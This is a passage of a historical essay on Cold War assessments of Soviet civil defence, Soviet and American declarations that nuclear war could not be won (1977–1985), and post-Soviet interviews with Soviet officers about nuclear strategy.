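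The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978) described an organisation with more than 100,000 full-time staff. Including every civilian unit, the total was over 16 million people, many of whom did little. The Soviets had shelter space for about 110,000 leaders, including some 5,000 national and republic officials, 63,000 lower-level officials, 2,000 managers of key installations and 40,000 civil defence staff. A direct hit could destroy any of the fixed leadership shelters the Americans had identified.

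City dwellers had far fewer shelter places. The analysts estimated that the Soviets had built more than 15,000 blast shelters, which could hold 10 million people at one square metre each or 20 million at half a square metre. That was roughly 10 to 20 percent of the population of cities with more than 100,000 people. The share might rise to between 15 and 30 percent by 1985, but the cities were growing so fast that the number of people without a place would rise too.

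Staff pay, military civil defence units and shelter building cost about 400 million roubles in 1976, less than 1 percent of Soviet defence spending. The analysts could not estimate the cost of the rest of the programme. They calculated that the same three items would have cost about $2 billion in the United States, twice Team B's figure for the whole programme. But about 70 percent of the $2 billion was for manpower, which cost much more in America, so the dollar figure exaggerated the burden on the Soviet economy. Even Gouré's estimate of a billion dollars a year came to about $4 per person. Garthoff noted that this was slightly less than Sweden and West Germany spent, and far less than Switzerland did.

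The CIA's analysts disagreed with Jones about industry. He had said that the Soviets had put more than three-quarters of their new industry over the previous decade outside the large cities, and that they spaced factories so that one warhead could not destroy two. The analysts found that the Soviets had often built new plants beside old ones and had filled the open ground at fuel depots with more storage tanks. Both accounts could be partly true, since a new plant outside a large city may still stand next to an old one. But the analysts also found that capacity had grown proportionately more at existing sites than in new areas, which made industry more vulnerable.

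### Why the casualty figures differed

Jones and the CIA agreed that an attack on unevacuated cities would be a catastrophe. Jones told the senators that if the Soviets did not evacuate, "sure enough they would be destroyed". His 98 percent figure and the CIA's figure of more than 100 million casualties therefore apply to different situations. The table compares their assumptions.

| | Jones | CIA |
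|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | About three days for a full evacuation | From a few hours to a week or more |
| American forces | Fully alerted, with most submarines at sea | On ordinary daily alert |
| Targets | Included the evacuation areas | Military and economic sites, not the population as such |
| Result without evacuation | Destruction | Well over 100 million casualties, more than half of them deaths |
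| Result after two or three days | About 2 percent dead | Casualties and deaths cut by more than half |
| Result after a week or more | No separate figure | Casualties in the low tens of millions, about half of them deaths |

Two percent of the Soviet population was about 5 million people. The CIA's figures imply roughly 25 million deaths after two or three days' preparation, and perhaps 10 to 15 million after a week. Jones assumed a heavier American attack than the CIA did but estimated fewer deaths.

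Much of this difference probably came from assumptions about how quickly the Soviets could leave the cities and take shelter. Jones thought that even people who walked for one day and then dug in would be well protected. The CIA's analysts expected most of the urban population to need two or three days to get out, and the largest cities up to a week. Snow or a shortage of trains could slow the evacuation. Neither the analysts nor Gouré knew of an exercise that had emptied a large city, although Team B had mentioned human sources who reported practice evacuations of "heavily populated areas".

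Evacuees would also need protection from fallout. Boeing based its charts on shelters that cut the radiation dose to one two-hundredth of the level outside. If a person in the open would receive 4,000 rads, someone in such a shelter would receive 20, which is survivable. A basement that cut the dose only to a tenth would leave 400 rads, enough to kill about half of those exposed if they got no treatment. The CIA's analysts expected most evacuees to start out in improved basements and the inner rooms of rural buildings, and to get a high level of protection only after a week or so of work.

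The attacker could also adapt. Senator William Proxmire asked Jones what would happen if attacks continued daily or weekly for a long time. Jones replied that his calculation already used up every surviving American weapon, but that answer does not settle whether firing them over several weeks would kill more people. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reproduced by Atomic Archive, notes that a drawn-out attack could keep people in their shelters longer and delay rescue work. It also says that some blast shelters might not be habitable for as long as fallout would require.

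The CIA's totals included only casualties in the first month from the explosions and early fallout, leaving out later hunger and disease. The analysts regarded their result as a lower limit on casualties because they assumed the American weapons would not be aimed at people. They also assumed that American forces would stay on ordinary alert while the Soviets spent up to a week emptying their cities, which they admitted was unrealistic.

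Evacuation would have been especially hard to combine with a surprise attack. Proxmire asked why the United States would give the Soviets three days to evacuate. Jones agreed that Washington would know almost at once that an evacuation had begun, but said there was little it could do. He argued that attacking the evacuees would be suicidal because it would kill the hostages on whom deterrence depended. Washington could, however, have sent more submarines to sea and put more bombers on alert, as Jones assumed it would. Soviet planners could therefore hope to catch many bombers on the ground or to get most of their people out of the cities, but they were unlikely to manage both. The CIA (1976) translated an article whose Soviet author wanted a "secret" evacuation, but the later American study found that Soviet plans called for announcing it through the mass media.

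Jones mainly feared that, even without a surprise attack, the Soviets might evacuate their cities in a crisis and then demand concessions from an opponent whose people were still in theirs. This would have been a serious threat if Soviet leaders trusted the plan. The CIA's analysts thought Soviet leaders almost certainly believed that civil defence would improve their country's chances of survival, but could not be confident of how much protection it would give. The analysts did not believe it would "embolden" those leaders to accept a higher risk of nuclear attack. They inferred this from how uncertain the plan was, not from direct knowledge of what the leaders thought.

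### After the Soviet collapse

Later accounts describe public shelters in poor condition. Time's *Moscow's Secret Plans*, published after the Soviet Union broke up, describes flooded rooms and stolen bunk boards in a shelter under Moscow State University. Russians had long called their compulsory civil defence courses *grob*, which means "coffin" and comes from the first letters of the Russian words for civil defence. When a false air-raid alarm sounded in Perm in 1988, hundreds of thousands of people ran for safety and found many shelters locked, flooded or full of mosquitoes.

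The local officials responsible for the shelters in Perm evidently did not expect to need them soon. Relations with Washington had improved by 1988, so these officials may have taken the work more seriously ten years earlier. But CIA analysts found in 1978 that many factory managers and local officials resented spending money and labour on civil defence, and that much of the public was apathetic.

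The leadership took more care to protect itself. Time reports that several sources, including former KGB officers, described a vast bunker at Ramenki, outside central Moscow, with rail tunnels to the Kremlin. One KGB officer, who said he had helped build it, claimed it could hold 120,000 people and had food for up to 30 years. At half a kilogram per person a day, that would be more than 650,000 tonnes, so he was probably exaggerating or the supplies were for far fewer people.

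A bunker shows that leaders wanted to survive an attack, but not what they thought would be left of the country afterwards. The interviews published by the National Security Archive, in which former officials discuss weapons effects, are better evidence of that than flooded basement shelters.

### Other reasons for building shelters

The Soviet Union had a civil defence organisation before anyone had an atomic bomb. *Themes in Soviet Civil Defense Propaganda* (Banks, 1980), a study for the US Army's Russian Institute, traces it to 1932, when the government feared a revival of German militarism. A 1941 decree required training for men aged 16 to 60 and women aged 18 to 50, and the compulsory courses of the 1970s grew out of this requirement. The organisation ended the Second World War with experienced staff, heroes and prestige. It kept preparing for the kind of war it had just fought, and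 its manuals did not openly discuss the effects of nuclear weapons until the mid-1950s.

Habit and wartime memory can explain why the programme continued, but not why it grew after 1966. Some of the growth may have had domestic purposes. The CIA's analysts wrote in 1969 that the government also used civil defence to instil patriotism and discipline. Banks found that its propagandists warned of imminent attack and tried to strengthen confidence in the regime. Marshal Vasilii Chuikov, who ran civil defence until 1972, claimed that nuclear weapons would harm only people who neglected to use modern protective measures. Like the officers' promises of victory, his claim is weak evidence of what the leadership believed.

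Soviet planners may also have had smaller wars in mind. FAS suggested that civil defence measures of little use against an all-out American attack might still work in a limited nuclear war, and Garthoff named China as a possible opponent.

The Soviet leaders' bunkers fit mutual assured destruction quite well, because a government has to survive an attack to order retaliation. The United States built bunkers too. According to the CIA's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary*, about half a dozen American regional shelters could withstand 30 psi of blast pressure, while Soviet leadership shelters could withstand at least 50 psi.

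The American programme for the public was also much smaller. Proxmire put its cost at $80 million to $120 million a year. According to Atomic Archive, the United States had enough fallout shelter spaces on paper for its whole population, but many were just parking garages, subways and basements. The government wanted more, and in 1977 the Pentagon's civil defence agency hired the System Planning Corporation to study how at least half to two-thirds of Americans could survive a large attack after one or two weeks of preparation. Officials were also starting to plan the evacuation of high-risk areas.

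In 1982 Reagan proposed spending $4.2 billion over seven years on evacuation plans, shelters and related measures. *The New Case for Civil Defense*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, supported the proposal as a minimum. It warned that a Soviet lead in civil defence might tempt Moscow to attack, but argued that similar American preparations would make war less likely.

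## Public declarations that nuclear war could not be won, 1977 to 1985

Between 1977 and 1985, Soviet leaders said publicly that they did not seek military superiority, that expecting to win a nuclear war was madness, and that they would never use nuclear weapons first. Their exact words matter because a government can make one of these statements without accepting the others. It might give up superiority and still expect to come out of a nuclear war better off than its enemy, or promise not to use nuclear weapons first and still expect to win if its enemy did.

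The declarations contradicted what Brezhnev had said earlier. In 1964, according to The Christian Science Monitor, he predicted that a nuclear war would end "in the complete defeat of capitalism". At the 1971 Party Congress he stopped calling for Soviet weapons to stay superior and spoke of equal security for both sides. By 1974 he was saying that existing stockpiles could destroy all life on earth several times over. He may have changed his mind because both arsenals had grown so much. But he was also negotiating over arms by then, which gave him a reason to change his language even if his beliefs had not changed.

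### Tula, January 1977

On 18 January 1977 Brezhnev gave a speech in Tula, an arms-making city that was receiving a medal for its defence in 1941. He called it "totally unfounded" to claim that the Soviet Union was arming beyond its defensive needs and wanted superiority in order to strike first (Brezhnev 1977, *Brezhnev Speech*, the English text issued by the Soviet news agency TASS). He said that Soviet defences should be sufficient to deter an attack, and that he was trying to prevent both first and second strikes.

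Brezhnev told Soviet citizens on national television that Moscow did not seek superiority. The Christian Science Monitor called this his first explicit denial. By his own account, he had recently told American business leaders much the same, so the statement was new mainly because it was addressed to the Soviet public. He did not say whether anyone could win a nuclear war.

Brezhnev also complained that Western intelligence agencies and institutes were writing thick reports that misrepresented Soviet policy. The New York Times had published its account of Team B three weeks earlier. He did not name the panel, but he denied almost exactly what it had alleged.

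People who thought the speech was propaganda for SALT could point to its text, in which Brezhnev urged Washington to complete the agreement that he and Gerald Ford had outlined at Vladivostok in 1974 and warned that adding new questions would only delay it. The speech was plainly meant to influence Jimmy Carter, who was due to take office two days later. But a leader who really had given up on superiority would have wanted the same treaty and made the same appeal.

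Team B trusted what Soviet leaders told internal audiences and discounted their assurances to Westerners. Brezhnev spoke at Tula to Soviet workers and television viewers, but TASS sent the text abroad in English the same day. Any major speech by a general secretary reached both audiences, so no one could use Team B's rule to determine whether Brezhnev meant what he said.

Carter welcomed the speech. Soon after his inauguration he wrote to Brezhnev that he understood the Soviet Union would not strive for superiority and would need only enough defence to deter an enemy, and that the United States wanted neither more nor less for itself. In March, however, Carter proposed much deeper cuts than the Vladivostok outline, and Moscow refused. By the end of May Brezhnev was blaming Washington for the delay in the talks and warning that new weapons would be many times more destructive than the old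 (The Press, *Brezhnev says U.S. has stalled talks*, 1977). A year after the Tula speech, Harold Brown was still puzzled by the Soviet build-up.

The doves saw Brezhnev's speech at Tula as the end of a real argument in Moscow. The Christian Science Monitor thought Garthoff had put their case best. In their account, civilian leaders spent 1974 to 1977 establishing that the superpowers were equal and that nuclear war was unthinkable, while military writers resisted. The doves reasoned that officers would not have resisted a slogan meant only to deceive foreigners. After the speech, the defence minister and the commander of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact repeated Brezhnev's denial, and military spokesmen who had rejected the new line began to call parity a "reality".

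This is a good argument, but the officers may have resisted for reasons unrelated to whether a nuclear war could be won. Generals find it harder to ask for more weapons when their leader has declared that the country has enough. Their opposition suggests that they expected the new line to have consequences at home, perhaps for their budgets, but it doesn't show what either side thought would be left after a nuclear war.

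American analysts had paid little attention to such speeches. In May 1979 the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign media for the CIA, issued a study of Brezhnev and his country's "changing security policy". The Christian Science Monitor described it as perhaps the first publication to analyse the views of top Soviet civilians. Other analysts had mostly based their conclusions on military doctrine.

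### "Dangerous madness", 1981

In his report to the Party Congress on 23 February 1981, Brezhnev called it "dangerous madness" for the two sides to try to outstrip each other in the arms race or "to expect to win a nuclear war" (Brezhnev, 1982, *A Collection of Speeches and Articles*). The congress was the Party's highest forum, and officials throughout the country would study and quote the report, so it was much harder to dismiss than a remark to a visiting American.

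Brezhnev also attacked the "notorious Carter directive", evidently PD-59, for encouraging people to think that nuclear war could be limited and was therefore permissible. American officials had adopted the directive partly because they believed Soviet leaders took nuclear war-fighting seriously, and Brezhnev was now using it as evidence that the Americans did.

In October a Pravda correspondent asked Brezhnev about Ronald Reagan's claim that what Soviet leaders said "among themselves" showed they thought they could win a nuclear war. Brezhnev answered that among themselves they said exactly what he had told the congress. He added that anyone who started a nuclear war hoping to win it had decided to commit suicide. Whatever the attacker's strength or method, Brezhnev said, retaliation would follow and keep him from achieving his aims.

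Brezhnev's answer was about the side that starts a nuclear war, which Soviet writers always assumed would be the imperialists. Strictly read, it did not say that the Soviet Union would lose if it were attacked. But the sentence from the congress condemned any expectation of winning, whoever fired first, and his remark about the attacker's methods would apply to a Soviet preemptive strike as much as to an American surprise attack.

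Brezhnev had a large foreign audience in mind. NATO had decided in 1979 to deploy new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and at the congress he urged the governments due to receive them to reconsider. In October 1981 about a quarter of a million people demonstrated in Bonn. Moscow also had his Pravda answer circulated abroad. The United Nations' *Carta, de fecha 21 de octubre de 1981, dirigida al Secretario General* (1981), the Spanish version of a letter from the Soviet ambassador, shows that the ambassador asked for this on the day the answer appeared.

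Reagan had helped to create that audience. At a lunch with newspaper editors on 16 October, someone asked him whether the two sides could exchange some nuclear weapons without setting off a full nuclear war. "I don't honestly know," he replied, according to Time's *Some loose talk triggers an avalanche of anxiety and accusation*. His answer alarmed Europeans who feared that the superpowers might fight a nuclear war on their territory. On 2 November, three weeks before he visited Bonn, Brezhnev told the West German magazine *Der Spiegel* that a nuclear war in Europe would inevitably spread worldwide. NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan repeats limited N-war is possible* reported that Reagan said again soon afterwards that both sides might stop short of attacking each other's homelands.

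At a lunch, Reagan (1981), in *Remarks and a Question-and-Answer Session*, said the propaganda behind the European demonstrations came from the Soviet Union. He also said the Soviets would refrain from a first strike if they knew American retaliation would do them more damage than they were willing to accept. So he thought they could be deterred, which does not fit easily with the idea that they were confident of winning.

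On 21 October, Reagan (1981), in *Statement on United States Strategic Policy*, accused Moscow of issuing "several propaganda statements" to divide the United States from its allies. In the same statement he said that in a nuclear war "all mankind would lose". Brezhnev had said nearly the same thing in an answer published in Pravda that day, which Reagan did not mention.

Vladimir Bukovsky, a dissident who had spent years in Soviet prisons and psychiatric hospitals, thought Westerners were falling for an old trick. In *The Peace Movement and the USSR*, published in Commentary, Bukovsky (1982) argued that the "struggle for peace" had always been a cornerstone of Soviet foreign policy, because the early Bolsheviks had understood how gullible a longing for peace could make people. Communist officials sometimes spoke about Soviet peace proposals in similar terms. A writer in the East German party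 journal Neuer Weg (1982) boasted that the worldwide response to a Soviet offer on medium-range missiles had forced Washington to negotiate.

Bukovsky was right that Moscow used talk of peace against its adversaries, but that does not make every such statement false. A government that dreaded nuclear war would also have tried to keep new missiles from being placed within a few minutes' flight of its territory, and would have welcomed demonstrators who wanted the same thing.

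### The pledge of June 1982

On 15 June 1982 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, read a message from Brezhnev to a special session of the United Nations General Assembly on disarmament. In it, the Soviet Union promised not to be the first to use nuclear weapons, with immediate effect. Brezhnev (1982) justified the promise in *Message from L.I. Brezhnev* by warning that a nuclear war could bring the destruction of human civilisation and "perhaps the end of life itself on earth".

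The Christian Science Monitor's *They won't initiate N-use, Soviets vow at UN parley* (1982) noted that Moscow had made such promises before, but never as a public vow in an international forum. Shortly before the Tula speech, the Warsaw Pact had proposed that it and the Western countries jointly renounce first use, and NATO had refused. In 1982 Brezhnev made the promise unilaterally, but he left room to change course by adding that Soviet policy would "continue to take into account how the other nuclear Powers act".

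Moscow gave up little in Europe by pledging not to use nuclear weapons first. NATO expected to be outnumbered in a conventional war there and relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first if its armies were losing. A Soviet government that expected to win such a war would have welcomed both sides giving up first use. Soviet diplomats answered that in 1976 they had proposed a treaty renouncing all use of force, conventional as well as nuclear. But that treaty would have been another promise, and in return for it NATO would have had to give up its main means of deterring a Soviet invasion.

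The pledge also allowed the Soviet Union to launch on warning, since the Americans would then have fired first, and to attack NATO's nuclear weapons with conventional bombs. Inspectors could not confirm that Moscow meant to keep its word, because the same missiles could be used to retaliate or to strike first.

In a memorandum issued with the pledge and published by the United Nations, the Soviet government said that other states were deploying strategic forces on the assumption that they would use nuclear weapons first "in the hope of gaining the victory". Team B had inferred a similar hope from Soviet deployments. Neither the memorandum nor Team B's report acknowledged that the other side might be preparing for a war it expected to be a disaster.

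In July 1982 the defence minister, Dmitrii Ustinov, explained in Pravda what Brezhnev's pledge would require of the armed forces. They would have to give more attention in training to keeping a conventional conflict from becoming nuclear, and they would need stricter controls against unauthorised launches. Ustinov thus connected the pledge with officers' daily work, which Moscow did not need to do if it wanted only to impress the United Nations. Foreigners reading Pravda, however, could not check whether the training had changed.

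Sceptics compared the pledge with Moscow's earlier promises. A commentary in The Guardian of Liberty (1982), an émigré newspaper, recalled that the Soviet foreign minister had told the first disarmament session in 1978 that his country had never started a war and would not start one now. The Soviet army entered Afghanistan the next year. Soviet officials denied that this broke any promise, claiming that the Afghan government had invited the troops. A government could hardly explain away a nuclear first strike with such a claim, but after launching one it would have little reason to care about its reputation.

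Others compared the Soviet declarations with the country's arms buildup. After Brezhnev's death in November 1982, the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Truths of the Brezhnev Legacy* pointed out that the Soviet Union had added 733 nuclear-capable missiles and more than 4,000 warheads in a decade. This was a fair reply to anyone who claimed that Brezhnev had been disarming. It was weaker evidence that Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war, since a government expecting to be attacked would also have wanted more warheads.

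Pipes, who had served on Reagan's National Security Council staff in 1981 and 1982, was no more impressed by the declarations than he had been in 1977. He wrote in Commentary, in reply to a critic of his August 1984 article, that Soviet doctrine since the late 1950s had treated nuclear weapons as decisive and had therefore required "clear superiority". His evidence was military literature and new missiles. He did not discuss Brezhnev's denials, which Soviet leaders had by then been repeating for more than seven years.

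The critic, Edward Killham, a State Department adviser at the Naval War College, thought Soviet leaders were more likely to use nuclear weapons first out of fear than out of greed. He could not imagine a prudent Soviet leader choosing nuclear war unless that leader was convinced his enemies were about to attack. Pipes asked what they had to fear, since nobody was threatening the Soviet Union any more than anyone had been in 1927. Whether Soviet leaders did feel threatened became an urgent question in 1983.

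The intelligence estimates of the early 1980s took a middle position. They accepted that Soviet leaders knew each side could devastate the other even after being attacked, but held that Moscow was seeking forces able to fight and win a nuclear war and did not regard mutual vulnerability as permanent or desirable. Garthoff later noted a renewed tendency in those years to infer offensive intentions from the growth of Soviet strategic forces. The declarations seem to have persuaded the estimates' drafters that Soviet leaders feared nuclear war, or at least to have been consistent with that view, but to have had little effect on what the drafters thought the weapons were for.

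### How much a declaration can prove

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can hold the speaker to it. Such a statement can still be informative, but only if people who mean it are more likely to make it than people who do not. The larger that difference, the more informative the statement is.

The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a country's leaders believe nuclear war is unwinnable. Leaders who believe this would have a 90 percent chance of saying so in public. Leaders who do not would have a 70 percent chance of saying it anyway, because it would help them with foreign voters and in arms talks. Out of 100 such governments, 36 of the 40 sincere ones and 42 of the 60 insincere ones would make the statement. About 46 percent of the governments making it (36 of 78) would therefore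 mean it, so hearing the declaration should make the analyst only slightly more confident.

Now suppose that the government gives up some military strength, such as by scrapping the missiles best suited to destroying enemy silos. Sincere leaders might do this with a probability of 0.5, since many would be too cautious, and insincere leaders with a probability of 0.1. Then 20 of the sincere governments and 6 of the insincere ones would act, so the probability that a government that acted was sincere would be 20 out of 26, or about 77 percent. The act is stronger evidence even though half of the sincere governments would not do it.

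With the same numbers, an analyst would have learned more from silence than from the declaration. Only 4 of the sincere governments would decline to make the statement, compared with 18 of the insincere ones, so the chance that a silent government was sincere would drop from 40 to 18 percent. Americans were therefore right to press Soviet leaders for such statements, even if they put little trust in the answers.

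Brezhnev's declarations were also not independent pieces of evidence. Once he had told a Party Congress that expecting to win a nuclear war was madness, he was almost certain to say it again, whether or not he believed it. Five independent statements of this kind would raise the analyst's confidence to about 70 percent, but his repeated statements should raise it by less.

The best reply to the sceptics is that an insincere leader would have taken some risk in making these declarations. In the Soviet system, the general secretary's public words set the line that officers, teachers and propagandists had to follow. If he privately wanted his armed forces to believe in victory, telling the whole country that victory was impossible would undermine them. Fritz Ermarth thought that the Soviet system needed some belief in victory to prevent defeatism in the military. If so, an insincere leader would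 have had good reason to choose vaguer words. In the example, if this risk cut the probability that an insincere leader would make such a declaration from 0.7 to 0.4, hearing one would raise the analyst's confidence to 60 percent instead of 46.

This reply works only if officers changed what they wrote, and there is some evidence that they did. Their position on parity shifted after Brezhnev's Tula speech, and official texts began calling Soviet doctrine defensive in 1981. Ogarkov's 1983 remark about "suicides" echoed Brezhnev's answer in Pravda, and a 1984 article by Colonel Dmitriyev took the same line.

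Other officers invoked Brezhnev's authority without dwelling on this point. In September 1982 Skorikov, chief of the Soviet Air Force's main staff, cited the 1981 Party congress in *Lenin Passed On To Us*, an article that opened with American preparations for a nuclear attack. He described the Party as averting "a threat to all mankind", which agreed with Brezhnev. But he used the danger to urge officers to study harder, much as earlier writers had used the promise of victory.

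Western analysts picked out most of these examples because they were looking for change. Ogarkov also had his own reasons for playing down nuclear weapons, and as early as 1979 he had ruled out, in print, using them first. The evidence suggests that by the mid-1980s it had become awkward for Soviet officers to publish promises of victory in a nuclear war. That would have made the belief that such a war could be won harder to pass on to younger officers, but it did not oblige the General Staff to change its war plans, which foreigners could not read.

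### How Reagan came to use the same sentence

In March 1982 a reporter asked Reagan whether a nuclear war was winnable, and he said he did not believe "there could be any winners". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* describes this as backtracking after his officials' talk about fighting a nuclear war had caused a political backlash. According to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*, his aides urged him to take up the issue before public concern overwhelmed his plans for a military build-up, and he held his first evening press conference to reassure the country.

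In a radio address on 17 April 1982, Reagan said that everyone who had governed America in the nuclear age had had to recognise that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Reagan Library, 1982), a sentence he and Gorbachev would later agree on. He told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." The Stimson Center's *The Canonical Affirmation* (2019) dates his first use of the "cannot be won" sentence to a speech to the Japanese parliament in November 1983, about nineteen months too late. He used it again in his 1984 State of the Union address, according to the Council for Livable World's *Reagan on Nuclear War*.

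A Soviet analyst who reasoned as Richard Pipes did could easily have dismissed Reagan's statement that a nuclear war could not be won. Reagan faced a protest movement at home and nervous allies in Europe, and he gave up nothing by making the statement. Meanwhile, his officials were drafting secret guidance, signed by Weinberger, that told the armed forces to prepare for a "protracted nuclear war". Assuming that secret plans reveal what leaders believe and speeches only disguise it, the analyst would have concluded that Reagan thought a nuclear war could be won.

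Reagan probably did not believe that nuclear war could be won. According to the Hoover Institution, he went through a pacifist period in college and as president sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. His admirers have an interest in saying so, but his later readiness to discuss abolition with Gorbachev supports the claim. His case shows that a leader can sincerely reject nuclear war while his government plans in detail to fight one. This removes one of the main reasons for assuming that Brezhnev was insincere, though it does not prove that he was sincere.

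Reagan also became more willing to credit Soviet leaders with the same view. On 22 November 1982, twelve days after Brezhnev died, he said in another address published by the Reagan Library that Soviet leaders had "expressed a sober view of nuclear war" over the years. He was arguing for stronger American forces, and he added that the Soviets were very unlikely to attack if deterrence held. A year earlier, according to Pravda, he had said that they considered nuclear war winnable. He now needed that claim less, because deterring even a sober opponent requires strong forces.

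### Geneva, November 1985

At their first meeting, in Geneva, Reagan and Gorbachev jointly stated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also said that neither side would seek military superiority. Brezhnev had made both points on his own, at Tula and at the 1981 congress. Geneva was the first time an American president and a Soviet leader accepted them together, in words Reagan had been using since 1982.

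Each government could quote the joint statement against the other. Americans could cite Gorbachev's agreement if Moscow later built more missiles than it could need for defense, and Soviet officials could cite Reagan's if Washington spoke of prevailing. But neither leader gave up any weapons by agreeing to the statement. Reagan could hardly have refused after saying the same thing in speeches for three years, and Gorbachev would have looked much worse than Brezhnev if he had refused. The statement did not change Pipes's mind, as his 1986 interview showed.

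19FortyFive's *Quote of the Day By Ronald Reagan* credits the statement with helping to prepare the treaties that followed. The first, in 1987, abolished a whole class of medium-range missiles, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States did. An insincere government would probably have avoided such a sacrifice, so it is much better evidence of what Gorbachev believed than anything he signed in Geneva. It is weak evidence of what Brezhnev believed, who had spoken of madness and suicide while continuing to deploy the missiles that Gorbachev gave up.

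## What Soviet officials said after the Cold War

By 1990 many of the officers and engineers who had prepared the Soviet Union for nuclear war were retired or close to it, and some were willing to talk to an American. Hines (1995) compared their answers with what Americans had believed during the Cold War in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, a doctoral thesis for the University of Edinburgh. He had commanded a company of American troops in Germany and then worked with analysts of the Soviet threat in Washington for about nine years.

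The Pentagon paid for much of the work through BDM, a contractor. The client was its Office of Net Assessment, which compares American forces with those of rivals and was then directed by Andrew Marshall. BDM finished its report in September 1995, and the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, published it in 2009.

### Who asked and who answered

*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995) collects interviews with 22 Soviet and seven American officials and analysts. The most senior Soviet interviewee was Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff from 1984 to 1988. General Andrian Danilevich had advised successive chiefs on doctrine and directed the writing of a secret three-volume work on strategy. General Makhmut Gareev had run the General Staff's training, and Vitalii Tsygichko had built mathematical models of a European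 war for military intelligence. Vitalii Kataev, whose papers Podvig later used, also took part. The others included missile designers, rocket officers and an aide to Dmitrii Ustinov.

None of the officials interviewed had sat on Brezhnev's Politburo. Brezhnev, Ustinov and Andrei Grechko, the defence minister from 1967 to 1976, were all dead. Marshal Ogarkov agreed to an interview but died before it took place. Akhromeev gave two interviews before killing himself in August 1991.

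Hines asked each man much the same questions: whether the leadership had accepted parity and deterrence, what effects it expected a nuclear war to have, when it meant to fire, whether such a war could stay limited, and who decided which weapons to build. He tried to see people alone and to avoid telling one man what another had said. At first many refused to be alone with a foreigner, so he sat through group meetings and used them to arrange separate ones. Some took three or four years to speak freely.

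In late 1991 he also interviewed Harold Brown, James Schlesinger, Zbigniew Brzezinski and other American officials. On each question he set out what American analysts and officials had thought and what the Soviet witnesses said, then judged who had been more accurate.

### Could anyone win?

Iurii Mozzhorin directed the missile industry's main research institute, which modelled a nuclear war with the United States. In June 1968 he presented the study to a scientific council of the Defence Ministry, with Grechko in the audience. He told Hines in 1993 that by the institute's calculations the Soviet Union could not win, whether it struck first or waited to retaliate. The ministry suppressed the findings.

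Grechko still preferred to strike first. He may have disbelieved the study or thought that striking first would make a ruinous war slightly less damaging. By showing that a first strike would fail, the study also helped Mozzhorin's own case for stronger silos, which make sense for a country that plans to retaliate. He had been arguing for them since at least 1966.

The best-known story comes from Danilevich, who said he was there. In a 1972 exercise, officers briefed Brezhnev, Grechko and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, on an imaginary American first strike. In the scenario, the strike had killed 80 million Soviet citizens, destroyed 85 percent of the country's industry and shattered the army. The officers then gave Brezhnev a real button and asked him to order retaliation. According to Danilevich, he turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked Grechko several times whether this was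 "definitely an exercise".

Brezhnev may have been afraid of starting a real war by accident, and that fear would not show what he thought would be left after one. The figures he had just heard are better evidence. Eighty million people were about a third of the population, and far more than the 30 million whose loss Pipes thought the country could absorb. A leader who believed the briefing could hardly have expected to win after being struck first. But the exercise did not cover a Soviet first strike. Only Mozzhorin's study did, and Danilevich's account does not mention whether Brezhnev ever saw it.

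Danilevich said that from then until 1990, no political leader took part in a nuclear exercise or asked seriously about the General Staff's nuclear strategy. This is consistent with the leaders finding the subject unbearable, but it also meant that the generals wrote the war plans without supervision.

The military kept the 1972 results from circulating. Later models assumed that some American warheads would miss or fail to explode, which lowered the predicted losses to a more acceptable level. Danilevich said this was done to protect morale, and conceded that people accepted the possibility of survival until the early 1980s. The National Security Archive goes further than Danilevich when it summarises the interviews as showing that no one in the leadership believed in survival. Officers who saw only the later models had some official grounds to hope for survival.

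Tsygichko said the Soviet Union had to maintain for ideological reasons that it could win a nuclear war, but that this idea was "theoretical" and the General Staff never worked out what victory would consist of. Its planners calculated how much damage they could do to the enemy and hoped that "pockets" of civilisation would survive at home.

Yet Tsygichko also thought that the leaders were prepared to enter a nuclear war in some circumstances. He inferred this from the enormous sums they spent on shelters and food stocks, even though scientists had warned that fallout would kill whatever survived the explosions. His inference is open to the same objection as Team B's. Still, he interpreted the shelters much as the American hawks did, which is striking given his access to the General Staff's modelling.

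### The battlefield models

According to Hines, the Soviet General Staff before the 1970s expected that an army in Europe advancing 20 to 30 kilometres a day with conventional weapons would advance 40 to 50 once it used nuclear weapons, because the explosions would open gaps in NATO's defences.

Tsygichko's models, built in the early 1970s, showed the reverse. If the two sides fired only 2 percent of their available nuclear weapons, all operations would stop for two days while surviving commanders found out what they had left. Using 20 to 25 percent would destroy whole army groupings and throw millions of tons of toxic material into the air. Strikes on all of NATO's airfields would contaminate Eastern Europe and part of the Soviet Union.

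Soviet planners also expected each nuclear explosion to kill more soldiers than American planners did. They concluded from tests on dogs and old German data that a blast pressure of 7 pounds per square inch was enough to kill a person, whereas American scientists put the average lethal pressure at about 40. An American who assumed that Soviet generals were using American figures would have greatly overestimated how comfortable they were with nuclear weapons on the battlefield.

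Tsygichko said that the chief of the General Staff received a five-page summary of the results. The General Staff accepted the results and sent them to the Central Committee, which rejected them, ordered new nuclear weapons for the European theatre and told the officers to keep planning to use them. In his account, the soldiers lost faith in battlefield nuclear weapons before the politicians did. American doves had supposed the opposite when they contrasted sober Party leaders with belligerent marshals.

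Danilevich said that by 1981 the General Staff had concluded that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic and would hinder its operations in Europe. Akhromeev dated the change earlier, saying that by the early 1970s even the more conservative generals saw no real military use for them. This conclusion is easier to believe than a general's claim to have wanted peace, because it rests on the professional concern that the army could not advance through the damage. It also led the General Staff to put its effort into winning in Europe with conventional forces. It does not show that the officers had given up on their intercontinental missiles, which had a different task.

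Danilevich also said that in the early 1980s Fidel Castro pressed Moscow to be tougher with Washington, and even to consider nuclear strikes. By his account, the Soviet government sent experts to explain what strikes on the United States would do to Cuba's environment, and Castro dropped the idea.

### Superiority and preemption

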